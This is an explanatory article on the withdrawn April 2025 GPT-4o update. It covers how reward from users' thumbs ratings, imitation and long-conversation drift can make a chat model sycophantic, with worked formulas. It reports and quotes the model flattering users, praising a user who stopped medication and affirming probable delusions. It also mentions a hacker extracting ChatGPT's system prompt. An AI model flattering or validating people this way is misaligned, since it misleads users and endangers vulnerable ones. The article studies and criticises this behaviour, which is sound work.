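# Reverting the April 2025 GPT-4o update as a remedy for training on user approval

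## How a chat model is trained, and three sources of validation

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It drew public attention in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) named a new training signal, which drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a probable contributor. The rollback returned users to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. How much a rollback can fix depends on where the behaviour came from, and a chat model can acquire a tendency to affirm people at several points in its development and use.

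### Training

A model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that such a model does not follow instructions and reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately. These patterns include whatever people write to one another, including consolation and flattery. Given a question, a base model may continue with further questions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) had to filter out such replies when they tested base models for sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

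Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers pair prompts with good replies, and the model learns to imitate the replies token by token, much as it learned to imitate web pages during pretraining. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so an older model's habits can pass into a newer one through the replies the older model wrote.

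Imitation does not teach a model that one acceptable reply is better than another. Preference training does. In its classic form, annotators compare replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply *a* to reply *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

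P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)*]))

A gap of zero means even odds; a gap of 2 means that annotators should choose *a* about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Unchecked, this can pull a model a long way from sensible prose, and *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the common brake, a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. In that role the SFT model is the reference policy. Training then maximises the average of

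*r(x, y)* − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of the reference policy, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, dispenses with the reward model and adjusts the weights from the pairs of replies themselves. Some developers add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

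A commercial assistant has to satisfy more than one standard, so developers often use more than one score. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) mentions separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published rules and whether users like the answer. Each such score is a reward signal, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

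*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

OpenAI does not give its formula or the signals' weights in its account, but it does state that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. Adding a signal that rewards opposing behaviour can therefore make an existing signal lose its influence, even if nobody removes it.

Reward from user approval comes from users' own reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A paid annotator usually compares replies to a stranger's problem, under instructions, whereas a user rates a reply about their own life. The user seldom has a second reply to compare it with, and may be rating how it felt to read.

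### What the model reads before it replies

A deployed checkpoint's weights stay fixed, but its replies still vary with the text it receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its statement of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI adds the messages in the system role, which users typically do not see. This text, called the system prompt, can set a tone or forbid a habit across a whole product, and OpenAI can change it without retraining the model.

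The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the model can process at once. These tokens include the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, and the model has no other record of the conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the window, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not be aware of this. Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules, but those messages remain part of the input.

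ChatGPT's memory extends this across conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced it as a store of details that users ask ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT picks up by itself. On 10 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI expanded it for paying subscribers to draw on all their past conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* likens the feature to custom instructions (standing directions that a user writes for every chat) and explains that relevant information from past chats "may be added to new ones". Memory of this kind works through the context, so two people can get different answers to the same sentence, or one person can get a different answer in a chat that looks new, without any change to the weights. By the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory could also draw on files and connected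 applications such as Gmail.

### Agreement, capitulation and validation

Because plenty of agreement is harmless, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization* as inappropriate agreement. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count, so their grading scheme begins with how well supported the user's claim is and then turns to the reply.

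Sycophancy can be defined strictly when a claim has a checkable answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) writes *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's response and *y*\* for the true answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y*\*. The paper counts only cases in which the model gives *y*\* to a neutral question, which separates sycophancy from ignorance. It treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour, since a model can flatter someone without accepting any claim.

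Capitulation is giving up a stated answer because the user objects, without a new reason. Researchers have studied it often because it is easy to test by objecting to a model's correct answer and checking whether the model changes it. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that dealt with open surrender or agreement on verifiable claims, against 11 that dealt with open endorsement of a user's emotions. They also surveyed 106 experts, who readily recognised flattery as sycophantic but were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism. The largest part of the literature therefore concerns a behaviour somewhat different from the one that caused alarm in April 2025, and a remedy that works against capitulation may do little to reduce the behaviour seen then.

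Validation means affirming a user's belief, feeling or plan, including a delusional or despairing one. It can be emotional ("anyone would feel hopeless") or moral ("you were right to cut them off"), and often there is no correct answer to check it against. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places sycophancy at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, or roughly between getting along with the user and staying truthful. It also grades sycophantic replies by severity, which includes their possible consequences outside the conversation.

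Those consequences are worst for a person who is deluded or suicidal. Someone who believes that strangers are sending him signals can't look up the truth as he could the date of a battle, and the judgement that would ordinarily catch his error has failed. Cheng (2025) observes that people often bring personal problems to an AI system in the hope of an outside opinion, and that unwarranted affirmation can reinforce maladaptive beliefs and let them act on a selective reading of events. A suicidal user may not state anything false, but agreeing with him that things are hopeless, or that his family would be better off without him, supports a plan that he cannot undo.

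Routinely contradicting such users would be a poor remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that wrongly agreeing with a user can reinforce a delusion, while wrongly disagreeing can lead someone to abandon a correct medical decision or an accurate perception. They also divide claims that nobody can verify into grounded ones, such as a complaint that the boss shouted, and distorted ones, which have features that would concern a mental health professional.

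The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that the assistant should affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. In its example, a user thinks that television newscasters can read his thoughts. An acceptable reply notes that minds can find patterns in coincidence and asks about times when the newscasters did not match his thinking. Calling the idea perfectly sensible is a violation. If the user adds that the broadcasts are beginning to stress him, the same gentle questioning is not enough, because it ignores his distress. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list the handling of false or unsupported premises among the points it clarified.

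### One message, three possible sources

In an invented example, a user writes, "I stopped my medication three weeks ago, and now I can see the hidden messages that are meant for me." The model replies, "That took real courage. You are noticing what other people miss." This reply praises a risky decision and confirms a probable delusion. A better reply would take the user's experience seriously, avoid confirming that the messages are real, urge the user to promptly call the doctor who prescribed the medication, and ask whether the user is safe.

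Reward from user approval could produce the validating reply. In a made-up example, the main reward signal, which tracks accuracy and safety, gives the validating reply 0.2 and the better reply 0.8. The approval signal, which tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives them 0.9 and 0.4, since a person in this state may well welcome the first and resent the second. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on approval, the better reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.34. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the validating reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.52. The order flips once the main signal's weight falls below about 0.45. Nobody has to intend this result, and no user in the training data has to have sent this message, because the model can carry over what earned approval in milder cases.

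To identify this source, an experimenter would change the reward and check whether the reply changes. They would train the same reference policy twice on the same prompts, once with the approval signal and once without, then send both models the medication message many times, since a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. Comparing a company's model before and after an update is a weaker test, because an update usually changes other things as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the stricter test. They trained a small open model against pairs of scoring rubrics, one emphasising a value such as supportiveness and the other suppressing it. An automated judge applied the rubrics, so the experiment varied the reward but did not use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users.

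A model could produce the same words through imitation, even if training never rewarded approval. Pre-training text contains many announcements of hard decisions followed by congratulations, and some forums where believers in hidden messages encourage one another. SFT examples add warm replies to people who have left a job or a marriage. "That took real courage" is a good reply to many of these people, but a model that has learned to respond this way may say the same to someone who has stopped taking an antipsychotic.

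In this case the validating reply already appears before preference training. Checking for it requires the intermediate checkpoints, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues ran the same sycophancy tests on the checkpoint from each training stage of three model families whose developers did release them, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Base models are harder to compare because they have not learned to take part in a chat. The experimenter has to present the message as a question-and-answer text for the model to complete, and a model that doesn't validate the user may simply have failed to answer. If the SFT checkpoint already validates the user, preference training did not introduce the behavior, but this result doesn't show how much of it came from the example replies and how much from the text the model trained on earlier.

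Long-conversation drift is a change in behaviour over many turns while the weights stay fixed, and it can happen in a model that shows no fault in short tests. The user might have spent two hundred messages on a lost job, bad sleep and a growing belief that they had been chosen. The model may have agreed early on that one coincidence was striking, and later started using the user's vocabulary. By the time the medication message arrives, the context window is full of messages that treat the signs as real, many of them written by the model, and a validating reply is the natural continuation.

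Drift occurs when the same checkpoint gives a sound reply to the medication message at the start of a conversation and the validating reply only after many turns. The test needs to separate the effect of length from that of content, since a long discussion of tax law might not cause this change. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare fixed contexts: a user profile, a conversation full of personal detail, generic text, or nothing. However, their conversation histories are pre-written and the model produces only the last reply, so the design cannot detect a user and a model encouraging each other turn by turn. If the test is run in ChatGPT itself, memory may also carry material from old chats into a new one, so the short condition requires a temporary chat with personalisation switched off.

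The sources can also combine. Reinforcement learning works on replies that the model already writes at least occasionally, so a model may first learn validating replies by imitation and then write them more often because they are rewarded. If an older model trained on thumbs ratings writes the SFT examples for a newer one, the newer model may learn to validate by imitating it. The checkpoint test will then show validation before preference training, even though it originally came from user approval. Drift starts from whatever replies the weights make likely. For example, the SFT checkpoint might validate the medication message in 5 per cent of attempts, training with an approval signal might raise this to 20 per cent, and a hundred turns of a conversation that encourages validation might raise it to 60. Without the approval signal, the rate for an opening message would fall back to about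 5 per cent. The rate at the hundredth turn can't be inferred from these figures, because a model with a lower starting rate might drift less or might reach the same rate. Finding out would require testing both models at both lengths.

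## The April 2025 update and OpenAI's diagnosis

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between its ChatGPT launch in May 2024 and the end of April 2025, all meant to change the model's personality and helpfulness. Staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one new version. OpenAI told the public little about what the updates contained. Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes for the 27 March version were a single tweet promising better handling of detailed instructions, "improved intuition and creativity" and fewer emojis.

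The April version began to reach users on 24 April, and the rollout finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reprinted the official note, which listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a "more proactive" manner in conversation. The note did not mention users' ratings. According to Neowin, OpenAI gave no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify, and offered the new version only in ChatGPT. Developers could not yet use it through the API, which lets them call a model with their own system prompt. This later made it hard for outsiders to find out what had gone wrong.

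Altman soon conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering), The Decoder reported. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, which included at least one release before the April update. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the swap. On Tuesday afternoon, Fortune reported, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and hoped paying users would follow later that day. By late Tuesday, all users had an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

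OpenAI described the version it restored only as the previous one, and accounts differ on which it was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) identify it as the late-March update, known inside OpenAI as GG, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The Wall Street Journal also reported a return to a March version. March is more credible because it fits OpenAI's word "previous" and because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

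### What the withdrawn model wrote

Over the weekend, users posted hundreds of screenshots, many of them comic. One Reddit user presented ChatGPT with a plan to sell, literally, "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing, in a reply that Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. According to the title of the Reddit post, the model also urged the user to put $30,000 into the plan. Another user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint.

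In a more serious case, a Reddit user announced that he was going to stop taking his medication, and ChatGPT's answer began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which collects public reports of the episode, describes a user who claimed to have stopped medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of this user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". This exchange resembles the invented one about stopped medication and hidden messages.

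Screenshots are limited evidence. The Wall Street Journal notes that users had started baiting the model, and replies to bait show what the model could write but not how often it wrote such things to sincere users. Screenshots also leave out most of the context, including the user's custom instructions and anything ChatGPT's memory had added. One complaint that Georgetown Law cites came from someone who had talked to the model for an hour before it began insisting that he was a messenger from God. The hour of conversation might have contributed as much to that as the new weights did. Still, OpenAI did not dispute the general picture and acknowledged that the update had gone beyond flattery.

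### The system-prompt explanation

For a day or two, many observers thought a few lines of the system prompt had caused the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X after the Sunday patch that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt before and after the patch, and Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The patch had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

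Willison later updated his comparison to record that OpenAI had confirmed that the instruction to match the user's mood was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a stopgap while the company rolled back the model. Other observers told him that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer than the trouble had lasted. He had at first accepted the explanation in the absence of a denial. It was simple, it rested on a statement from inside OpenAI, and such an instruction could plausibly lead a model to cheer on an elated user or become gloomy with a despairing one.

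The order of events is also evidence against the prompt being the cause. If the old wording had caused the problem, replacing it on Sunday night would have fixed it, and OpenAI would have had no reason to give up the new version's other improvements on Monday. OpenAI claims only that the patch reduced "much of the negative impact". That partial success doesn't show that the old wording was at fault, because an instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery that comes from the model's weights. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a newsletter essay on how developers train assistants, stresses that the update changed the model's weights as well as its prompt.

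A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. The instruction to match the user's mood may have done little harm with the March weights but more with the April weights, which were more sycophantic. McLaughlin's remark is consistent with this. Testing it would require sending the same messages to all four combinations of the two checkpoints and the two prompts. OpenAI could have run this test but has not published one. Outsiders could not, because they never had access to the April weights without OpenAI's prompt. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that instructions could go far enough in any case. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid obvious sycophancy.

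### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI published its explanation in two parts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, while the rollback was finishing. OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the default personality to make it "more intuitive and effective", but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user may enjoy praise at first and later regret acting on it. The resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". This short first account does not mention memory, fresher data or the balance between reward signals.

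The account of 2 May is much longer and names more causes. The update contained "candidate improvements to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI gave the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one example. It believed the combined changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. It added that user feedback can "sometimes" favour more agreeable replies, "likely amplifying" the shift.

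OpenAI held the parts of its diagnosis with different degrees of confidence. It stated as fact that the update introduced a thumbs signal, said it believed the changes had jointly weakened the primary reward signal, and said user feedback had likely amplified the effect. It was more guarded still about memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. An extra reward signal can plainly dilute an existing one, since the two are added together. It is less obvious how changes to memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal, and OpenAI did not explain this.

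The two posts also describe OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently. In April OpenAI described training its models on these ratings as ordinary practice, but in May it called the signal built from them "additional". Willison, commenting on the May post, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings indirectly, for instance to choose examples or compare versions, and only now turned them into a separate score during reinforcement learning. Lambert infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, whereas a standard reward model learns from pairs of replies. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

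Later accounts left out much of this. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, "specifically" the thumbs reactions. That sentence combines a phrase from the April post with an example from the May post and omits the other changes. Georgetown Law likewise attributes the episode to heavier weights on user satisfaction. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* more carefully says that OpenAI traced the problem "at least in part" to an overreaction to user feedback. The thumbs signal deserves special attention because it was the only new reward signal that OpenAI named and the only change it described as pulling directly towards agreement. But OpenAI did not claim that the signal alone caused the behaviour, or that the behaviour would have been absent without it.

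Showing that one change caused the sycophancy would require retraining the April version with each change left out in turn (the thumbs signal, the memory changes, the fresher data) and measuring sycophancy in each result. Testing each change by itself before launch, as OpenAI did, cannot replace this because it can miss how the changes interact. In a made-up example, each of three changes alone raises the share of flattering replies from 5 per cent to 6, which nobody notices, but all three together raise it to 30. Removing the thumbs signal might then lower the share to 8 per cent, but if removing the memory changes instead did the same, calling either one the cause would be arbitrary.

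Neither post reports a test of this kind, and none appears to have been published since. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged for independent verification. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the cause more firmly than OpenAI did. They report that, after the rollback decision, various teams examined the ingredients of the update and "discovered the culprit", which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The teams may have run such a test, but the article does not describe how they reached their finding, and OpenAI was still writing "may" and "likely" within the same week. The reporting strengthens the case that reward from user approval was the largest contributor, but it gives no one outside OpenAI a way to check this or to estimate how much it contributed.

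### Why the review did not stop it

OpenAI's checks on the April version before release included offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts with no live users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm by a malicious user. They also included questions about suicide and health, but responding to a person who asks for information about suicide is a different problem from responding to one who wants his despair confirmed. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as mirroring a user and emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of that process. It is hard to excuse the omission by saying the problem was new, since OpenAI's own *Model Spec* included a rule against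 sycophancy and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The new version did well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that a version staff called HH stood out among the handful of candidates that reached this stage. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

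Only the human testers objected. By OpenAI's account, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. Employees who spoke to the New York Times described a sharper warning. They said the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language, and set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may both be true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' unfavourable impressions, a decision it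 later called "the wrong call".

User approval therefore influenced both the reward signal and the decision to launch. A test is a useful check on training only if it can catch flaws that the training signal misses. If users' ratings favour agreeable replies, a model trained on them becomes more agreeable, and an A/B test that counts the same kind of rating records the change as an improvement. A company that builds several candidates and releases the one users like best also favours the most flattering candidate, other things being equal. Removing the thumbs signal from training would not prevent this.

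Reporting by the Wall Street Journal suggests that both routes predated the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a December 2025 article in which people involved in training described a method known inside OpenAI as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies to the same query, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where, as in the training method, people compare two replies and pick the one they prefer. The Journal's sources add that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The February 2026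 article repeats the account of training on millions of comparisons.

The accounts call for some caution because they are anonymous recollections given months later, after families had begun to sue OpenAI. They also describe GPT-4o's training in general more than how the April version was trained, and choices between two replies are different data from the thumbs ratings that OpenAI named. If the accounts are right, however, OpenAI added the thumbs signal to a model that had already learned from user approval in another form. That would help explain why Altman complained about the last couple of updates and not just the latest.

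People disagree about how far OpenAI wanted this result. Lambert wrote in early May that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed the company had changed the model on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. He instead blamed an error in training and evaluation, because people who shape model behaviour at the leading laboratories had told him they were not thinking at all about keeping users coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the daily and weekly return rate had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. Both can be right, since the people who train a model's behaviour need not be the people who decide whether to release it. OpenAI could have released a flattering model without anyone there wanting one, as long as the launch process counted a user's return the next day as a success, whatever the reason for it.

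## How reward from user approval produces validation

A thumbs-up changes a model only through the scores that replies receive during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the effect of any set of scores on how often a model agrees with its users. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) The paper does not study thumbs ratings separately, but its result holds for any reward, including a weighted sum in which user approval is one term.

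### Reweighting the reference policy

The derivation starts from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty, except that Shapira and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1/β and not by β. In their notation a larger β therefore makes moving away from the reference policy cheaper and the optimisation stronger. The policy that maximises this objective is

π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

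*x* is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and *y* is a possible reply. The reference policy writes *y* with probability π_ref(*y* | *x*), and the trained model writes it with probability π_β(*y* | *x*). The total reward is *r*(*x*, *y*), and e is about 2.718. *Z*(*x*) is the average of e^(β*r*) over the reference policy's replies, and dividing by it makes the trained model's probabilities add to one.

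Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 1, a reply that earns one point more reward than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before training. A reply that the reference policy would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

Now let *A* equal 1 when a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it does not. The change in the rate of agreement on a prompt is

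new rate − old rate = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*(*x*)

where Cov is the covariance across the reference policy's replies. It is positive when agreeing replies carry more weight on average than the others, and agreement rises in exactly those cases. The reward does not have to track agreement as such. If users reward warmth, and the reference policy's warm replies also tend to be the agreeing ones, training on warmth raises agreement.

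Because *A* takes only two values, the same result has a simpler form:

new rate − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) · (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*(*x*)

The reference policy agrees with the user at rate *p*. Its agreeing replies have average weight *m*₁, and its other replies have average weight *m*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the reference policy agrees half the time and shrinks towards zero when it almost always or almost never agrees.

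An invented example shows how much this factor matters. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy validates a certain delusional message in 30 per cent of its replies. A primary reward signal gives validating replies −1 and all other replies 0. The weights are then e^(−1), or 0.37, for validation and 1 for everything else, and the new rate is

(0.3 × 0.37) / (0.3 × 0.37 + 0.7 × 1) = 14 per cent

The developer then cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.6 and adds a thumbs signal that is worth +0.8 to a validating reply. The total reward for validation becomes −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, its weight becomes 1.22, and the rate comes out at 34 per cent. Starting from a reference policy that validates the message in only 2 per cent of replies, the same two rewards give much lower rates:

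| Reward in training | Reference policy validates 30% | Reference policy validates 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 14% | 0.7% |
| Weakened primary signal plus thumbs signal | 34% | 2.4% |

The example follows OpenAI's diagnosis, in which new signals weakened the primary one, but OpenAI has published no weights and the real figures could be very different. The same change in reward adds 20 percentage points where the tendency to validate was already common and less than two where it was rare. That tendency comes from pre-training and SFT, and Yang and colleagues' tests of successive checkpoints suggest that SFT may matter more than preference training. Training the first model without the thumbs signal, but with the primary signal still weighted at 0.6, would give a validation rate of 19 per cent. Restoring the primary signal's full weight as well would bring the rate back to 14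 per cent.

A low starting rate gives less protection than the table suggests. The change of reward multiplies the odds of validation by about 3.3 in both columns, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would notice the difference between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent if it measured it. Training can also happen in rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference policy. If every round triples the odds, a rate of 2 per cent reaches 36 per cent after three rounds and 83 per cent after five.

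Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. When β is small, only average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than the others. When β is large, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh all the rest. Suppose that every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5 because it is unusually charming. Correcting replies then score 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for agreeing replies. If the reference rate of agreement is 30 per cent, training at β = 0.1 lowers it slightly, to 29 per cent, but training at β = 1 raises it to 71 per cent. A developer who had checked only that correcting replies score higher on average would not have foreseen this rise.

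The formula describes an ideal optimiser that finds the best policy for each prompt separately. Real training has limited computing time and adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so what a model learns on one prompt also affects its responses to others. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could alter the predicted effects, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

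### Whether reward models favour agreement

Optimisation amplifies a bias towards agreement in the reward, but the bias has to come from the ratings. For rewards learned from pairs of replies, Shapira and colleagues trace it to how strongly raters prefer agreeing replies to correcting ones. They measure this by taking the probability *P* that raters prefer the agreeing reply in each possible pair, then averaging the log-odds, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing replies minus the mean reward for correcting ones.

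Because of the averaging, strong disgust at a few replies can offset a mild liking for many. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is grotesque. Agreement wins more than half of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement. The tilt also depends on the prompt. Raters who like to see each user's opinion confirmed will reward agreement with both sides of a debate, so a developer can't remove the bias by balancing the opinions in the data.

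Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a tilt, using factual questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues had published with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly suggests that it can. In others, the user objects to an answer the model has already given. A language model wrote 128 replies to each prompt, with instructions to support the user's view in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

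Agreement scored higher than correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so training with them would lower agreement in some conversations and raise it in others. A company that looked only at the average might not notice a problem.

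The measurement has weaknesses. A model instructed to support the user probably also writes in a more encouraging and less hedged style, and a reward model may give that style a higher score regardless of how it scores agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief. Nearly all the questions concern facts, but someone who wants a plan or a grievance affirmed may not be asking about a fact.

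Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This leaves the weights unchanged, but a larger *N* has much the same effect as a larger β. As *N* grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. Some match was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the replies. However, the test does show that a tilt measured on replies written to order carries over to replies that a different model writes naturally. In the same experiment, a model after reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, though this compares only one pair of checkpoints.

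### Raters who wrote the prompt

A rater might prefer agreement for either of two reasons. An agreeing reply may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. This fits Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data, which, according to Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing reply is correct.

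Shapira and colleagues use the second reason to conjecture that if people partly reward replies that match their own beliefs, this bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They predict that training on such ratings makes both reward models and chat models more sycophantic than training on ratings from independent annotators does, but they did not test this. ChatGPT's thumbs data consists of such ratings, because only the user who asked for a reply can click the button under it.

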